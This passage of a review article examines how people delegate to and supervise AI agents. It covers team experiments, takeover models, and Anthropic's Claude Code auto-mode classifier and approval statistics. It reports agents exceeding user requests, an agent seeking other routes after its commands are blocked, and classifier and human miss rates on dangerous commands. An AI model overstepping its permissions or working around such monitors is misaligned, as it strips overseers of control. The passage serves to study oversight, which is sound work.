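Teams made few mistakes once they could see the agents' answers. They missed 3.7% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, and abandoned a correct answer on an agent's advice 1.5% of the time. In the preprint, teams initially got 42.8% of answers right and finished with 81.7%, compared with the 77.6% they would have gotten by always choosing the better of the two agents' answers. The low error rates don't establish that people are better at taking advice than at delegating, because the researchers judged muting against perfect foresight.

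The teams did much worse when one agent repeated their own mistake, missing 60.7% of the opportunities to adopt a correct answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to overweight evidence that supports what one already thinks. But in a quiz with thousands of possible answers, two independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so agreement is usually a good reason to keep an answer. The 60.7% covers only cases where the shared answer was wrong. To show bias, the researchers would have to compare it with how often teams were right to keep an answer that one agent shared.

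They also blame overconfidence. Stronger teams were more likely to reject correct suggestions, while weaker teams were more likely to accept wrong ones. Average teams best balanced the two errors. With only nine teams, one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern.

The agents' confidence scores were no more reliable. When people and agents disagreed, using these scores to choose between their answers was close to guessing. The image-recognition agent in Fügener and colleagues' experiment could choose well which decisions to give to people because its estimates were realistic, but an agent with confidence scores like those in the quiz could not.

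Explanations gave limited help. Those that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But the features of an explanation that best predicted whether the agent was right, such as coherent reasoning, were mostly different from those that predicted whether people chose its answer, such as quotations.

### When to take over from an agent

The delegation rule covers one decision at a time, but a person who takes over from a self-driving car usually keeps driving for a while, which affects many later decisions. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, model this situation formally. At each step, the person sees the current state of the road and either lets the agent act or takes over for a fixed number of steps, *h*. Each takeover carries a penalty, *c*. The person and the agent each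 have a policy, a fixed way of acting in every state, and their actions earn rewards, for example for driving fast without crashing. The aim is to maximize the total reward minus the takeover penalties.

In a simplified version of the model, the person should take over if they would earn more than the agent over the next *h* steps by a margin greater than *c*, the penalty for taking over. Suppose a takeover lasts 10 steps and has a 2-point penalty. In the left lane, the agent would earn 3 points over those steps and the person 8, so taking over gains 8 − 3 − 2 = 3 points. On an open road, the agent would earn 8 and the person 9, so taking over loses 1 point even though the person drives better. The person should therefore take over in the left lane but not on the open road. The full model also counts how the car's position after the takeover affects later rewards.

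A computer with complete information could work out the best moments to take over, but a driver can't because they don't know what the agent will do. Menkes and colleagues therefore propose showing people a few recorded drives before they start, since there may be no time to explain anything on the road. The recordings are meant to help people predict where the agent will drive badly, so that they take over there and leave it alone elsewhere. The recordings don't change how the agent or the person drives.

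A program selects the recordings. In the version the researchers tested on people, it trains a second model to imitate the agent from a small set of recordings, then scores the set by how well this model predicts the agent's actions in other drives. But predicting the agent doesn't always help people decide when to take over. The researchers point out that a needless lane change on an empty road hardly matters, yet their score still gives credit for predicting it.

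A test of the approach involved 160 people and a simulated car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. Some participants saw five recorded drives with a high score, and the others saw five with a low score. All participants then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen the high-scoring recordings chose better (p = 0.02).

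This result is evidence that people can use recordings to learn where an agent needs help. It doesn't show whether they would take over too often or too rarely, because they had to choose exactly one scene from each pair and faced no penalty for a takeover. The study also reports no ratings of trust or of the recordings, so it can't show whether people found the more useful recordings more satisfying.

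### Handing over a lot and checking it

Someone who can take decisions back doesn't have to get every handover right at the start. Chiatti and colleagues argue that handing over a lot and stepping in promptly may be better oversight than handing over little and never inspecting the result. In the example with 100 cases, a person who hands over everything starts with 80 right answers. If they then correct half of the agent's 20 mistakes and leave its right answers alone, they finish with 90, more than the 82.5 they could get by handing over exactly the right cases without checking them.

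However, checking everything could take as long as doing the work, and people may correct fewer than half of the mistakes. Similarly, participants in the 2025 firefighting experiment did not take back most of the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous agent had kept.

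## How users of AI agents change what they delegate as they gain experience

Most of the experiments described so far lasted about an hour or less, so they can't show whether people delegate more after months with the same agent. The AI company Anthropic has published usage data covering a longer period for Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. All Claude Code users could hand over and take back decisions, so the data can't show the effect of having that option.

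### Ways to hand over a command

A coding agent that is fixing a program may need to delete a file, install a package or upload its changes. Users of Claude Code have several ways to choose who decides whether the agent can take such actions.

| What the user does | Who decides whether a command runs | Effect on the allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects each command | The user, after seeing the command | None, because the user has the decision from the start |
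| Writes a rule that always allows certain commands | The agent, for those commands | Hands over a class of decisions in advance |
| Turns off all permission prompts | The agent | Hands over every decision |
| Turns on auto mode | A classifier, here a second AI model that checks commands | Hands over most decisions, but not to the agent doing the work |
| Interrupts the agent while it works | The user | Overrides the agent, and takes a decision back if the user then makes it |

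Users who approve each command are weighing the agent's advice. They delegate when they allow commands in advance, and they can take those decisions back by deleting the rule that allows the commands or returning to manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that searches and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check, while the classifier examines most other actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop the agent from deleting versions of the code on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision.

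When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

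| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

As people gained experience, they delegated more and also intervened more. Anthropic explains this as a change in how they supervise. When users approve each command, they can reject a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong.

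This explains the direction of both trends, but probably not the full size of the rise in interruptions. If the only change were that automatic approval grew from 20% to 40% of sessions, and all sessions had equally many turns, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each command and 21% when they don't to produce the overall rise from 5% to 9% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately, but a 21-fold difference seems large. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, or let the agent work longer at a time, which gives them more time to interrupt each turn.

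Most users who interrupt an agent don't seem to be taking a decision back. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and wanted to take the next step themselves in only 7%.

Whether people seem to intervene more or less over time also depends on the measure. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures compare calendar months rather than users' levels of experience, and they count interventions per session, so they don't contradict the rising rate per turn.

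The agent can also give a decision to the user by stopping to ask. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%.

Expertise in the task, as distinct from experience with the agent, also goes with more delegation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice at the task and 12 per prompt from an expert. Much of that gap reflects other differences, such as the kind of work. With those held constant, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or roughly 41% in total.

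### Who becomes an experienced user

The February comparison doesn't establish that experience changes how people supervise agents. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would help show whether individuals change how they supervise or whether the mix of users changes as some leave.

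The agent and its tasks changed too. Anthropic released new models during the period, and its number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Every new user also started with manual approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise from 20% to 40% may come from people who always wanted automatic approval but took a while to find the setting.

Software is also easier to check than most work because people can test it by running it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and its recommendation that regulators not require approval of every action favors that product.

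Anthropic suggests that the gradual shift reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but it didn't ask users in the study how much they trusted the agent or how satisfied they were with its explanations.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users who had explicitly set a different default kept it. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

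Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which the company took as a sign that many were clicking without reading. Users rejected 39% of plans, however, when the agent presented them for approval.

The company also compared manual review with the classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no consequences. The published totals imply this breakdown:

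| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6% (943 commands), so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check.

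Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who approve without reading may get through more prompts.

People might take more care with their own code than with a vendor's test project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The study is good evidence that routine approval can be a very weak safeguard, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to an engineer about to change their employer's database.

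In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic warned against using auto mode in place of careful human review of critical systems. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking users for approval, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

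In February, users who never opened the settings approved every action themselves, but since August the new default has been for those on affected plans to delegate approval. A jump in automatic approval after that date therefore wouldn't be evidence that people trust the agent more. The number of people who switch back to manual approval would be more informative, but the announcement came before the change and couldn't include it.

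### Approving without trusting

Users approved 97% of the actions they were asked to review, so manual review stopped only about 3%. Like any low intervention rate, this could mean that the agent was good or that users were inattentive. The rate leaves out commands that users had already allowed, and about 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

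The difference in approval between prompts and plans suggests that trust in the agent isn't the main influence on approval, since the same agent produces both. Plans are easier to understand than commands and come up less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. This gives people little explanation to rate.

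Users' own accounts also suggest fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Those 13 would look in a log file like people who trusted the agent enough to hand decisions over.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) had become less careful with permission requests over time. A similar share (31.8%) paid less attention once the agent had performed reliably, which is closer to trust than simply becoming less careful. One interviewee said they trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". When asked how they supervised agents, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected them, and 40.2% let them run with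 little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, so some probably did both, depending on the task.

In a survey of 153 chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that refining, correcting and approving answers correlated weakly with trust but strongly with satisfaction. The survey covered chatbots rather than agents, and it measured satisfaction with the chatbot rather than with its explanations. Still, the result is another reason not to treat approvals as a measure of trust.

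### Trust did not change when people got involved

Unlike a study of usage data, an experiment can control who gets to intervene. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step.

The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could control its execution. Those who controlled execution saw each action before it ran and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different action themselves, which amounts to taking back that decision. The others had to accept what the agent did.

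| Planning | Execution | People | Correct trust in the plan | Correct trust in the result | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 63 | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Automatic | With the user | 64 | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| With the user | Automatic | 61 | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| With the user | With the user | 60 | 50% | 65% | 56% |

Trust counted as correct, or calibrated, if a person trusted a good plan or result, or distrusted a bad one. The figures for trust in the result exclude tasks where editing had made the plan worse.

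Involvement had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the agent in a questionnaire, or on whether that trust was warranted. Of the 124 people who could intervene during execution, 114 changed at least one action, and together they chose an action themselves 445 times, about 0.6 times per task. This is the clearest case so far of people reporting similar trust whether or not they could intervene. But the researchers chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

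He et al. suspect that the plans were too convincing. Three of the six plans were flawed, yet between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them.

Whether user involvement improved the work depended on where the agent had gone wrong. For one task, the plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the task right, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. The plan for setting an alarm was already good, and people who could edit it made it worse. Success fell from 95% to 75% when execution was automatic, and from 89% to 82% when it wasn't. The plan for a trip to Japan was also good, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary, and giving people control over execution raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%.

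Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence. The study is limited because people with control over execution had to respond to every action, so it tested an obligation to check as well as an option to intervene. It is also limited by its agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of 2026. A better agent would make fewer mistakes for people to correct, and more of its plans would be good ones that people could make worse by intervening.

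### Whether experience makes people better supervisors

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they can better tell when the agent needs them. The controlled evidence gives this little support. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more (r = 0.28), but were slightly less often right about when to trust its results (r = −0.20).

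*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers varied whether the agent's code was correct, contained a hidden defect or failed a visible check. In every condition, participants could edit the code and question the agent.

People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. Their experience with agents had no detectable relation to how many defects they fixed, though a sample of 36 could be too small to detect a modest one. More skilled Python programmers fixed more defects, with beginners fixing 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

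People fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. Learning about their own mistakes may have helped, but practice could also explain the improvement. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that even one success can make people less watchful. People who spend months with an agent that is usually right might therefore learn to delegate without learning to spot its errors.

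### Deciding in advance and checking along the way

If people approve carelessly when prompts interrupt their work, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants approved each action, relied on an automated reviewer, or wrote their own rules for which kinds of consequence the agent could cause without asking, only after asking, or never.

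People who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they often said yes. In this group, 148 actions went ahead despite exceeding the user's request, of which 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran automatically. The group also approved a larger share of actions that exceeded the request than any other group did. The analysis was exploratory, but it shows that people who keep a decision for themselves don't always make it carefully.

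Asking users to check less often, but at better moments, may work better. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Each person tried both checking only at the end and checking at points in between. A model placed the intermediate checks by balancing the time each one takes against the time lost if a mistake spreads to later steps. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment didn't test whether they also work better than approving every step.
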